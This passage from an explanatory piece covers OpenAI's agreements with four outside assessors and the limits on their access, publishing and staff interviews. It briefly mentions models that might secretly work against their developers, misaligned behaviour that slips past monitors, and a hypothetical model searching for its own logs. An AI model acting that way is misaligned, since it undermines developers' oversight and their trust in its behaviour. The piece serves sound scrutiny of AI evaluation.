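On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for four outside organisations to study its models from inside the company. In September, Altman had promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz, who quotes the announcements, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of Altman's promise.

| Assessor | What it will study | Main limits |
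|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors may have missed | One run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet final |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on internal-only models |
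| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's assignment most resembles the transcript reading in the invented case. Its staff can decide what to look for within the chosen run, so they may find behaviour that no required test covers. Such a finding would show what OpenAI's monitors had missed, but not whether OpenAI's employees used to catch such behaviour.

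According to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessors will mainly check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and none will have access to the company's Slack messages. METR had asked to investigate internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. An assessor who can't read staff messages can't easily find out why the June test continued.

The most important restriction for anyone studying unwritten practice is in Apollo's agreement, which bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

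There are good reasons for some rule of this kind. Employees can be mistaken or pass on rumours, and a public report should not present an unsupported complaint as fact. A formal confirmation would also be stronger evidence than an anonymous remark, particularly where the law bans misleading statements about safety.

But the rule favours findings that leave records. If the researcher tells an Apollo assessor that she saw a model search for its own logs, the assessor can ask for the transcripts and publish the result. She might add that her team used to stop runs over behaviour like this, and that her manager now asks which threshold it concerns. There may be no document that shows either, and OpenAI would have to confirm in writing that its own practice had declined.

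Employees may also be reluctant to talk to the new assessors. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the company was right, the dismissals could make others more cautious. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate with the company for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.
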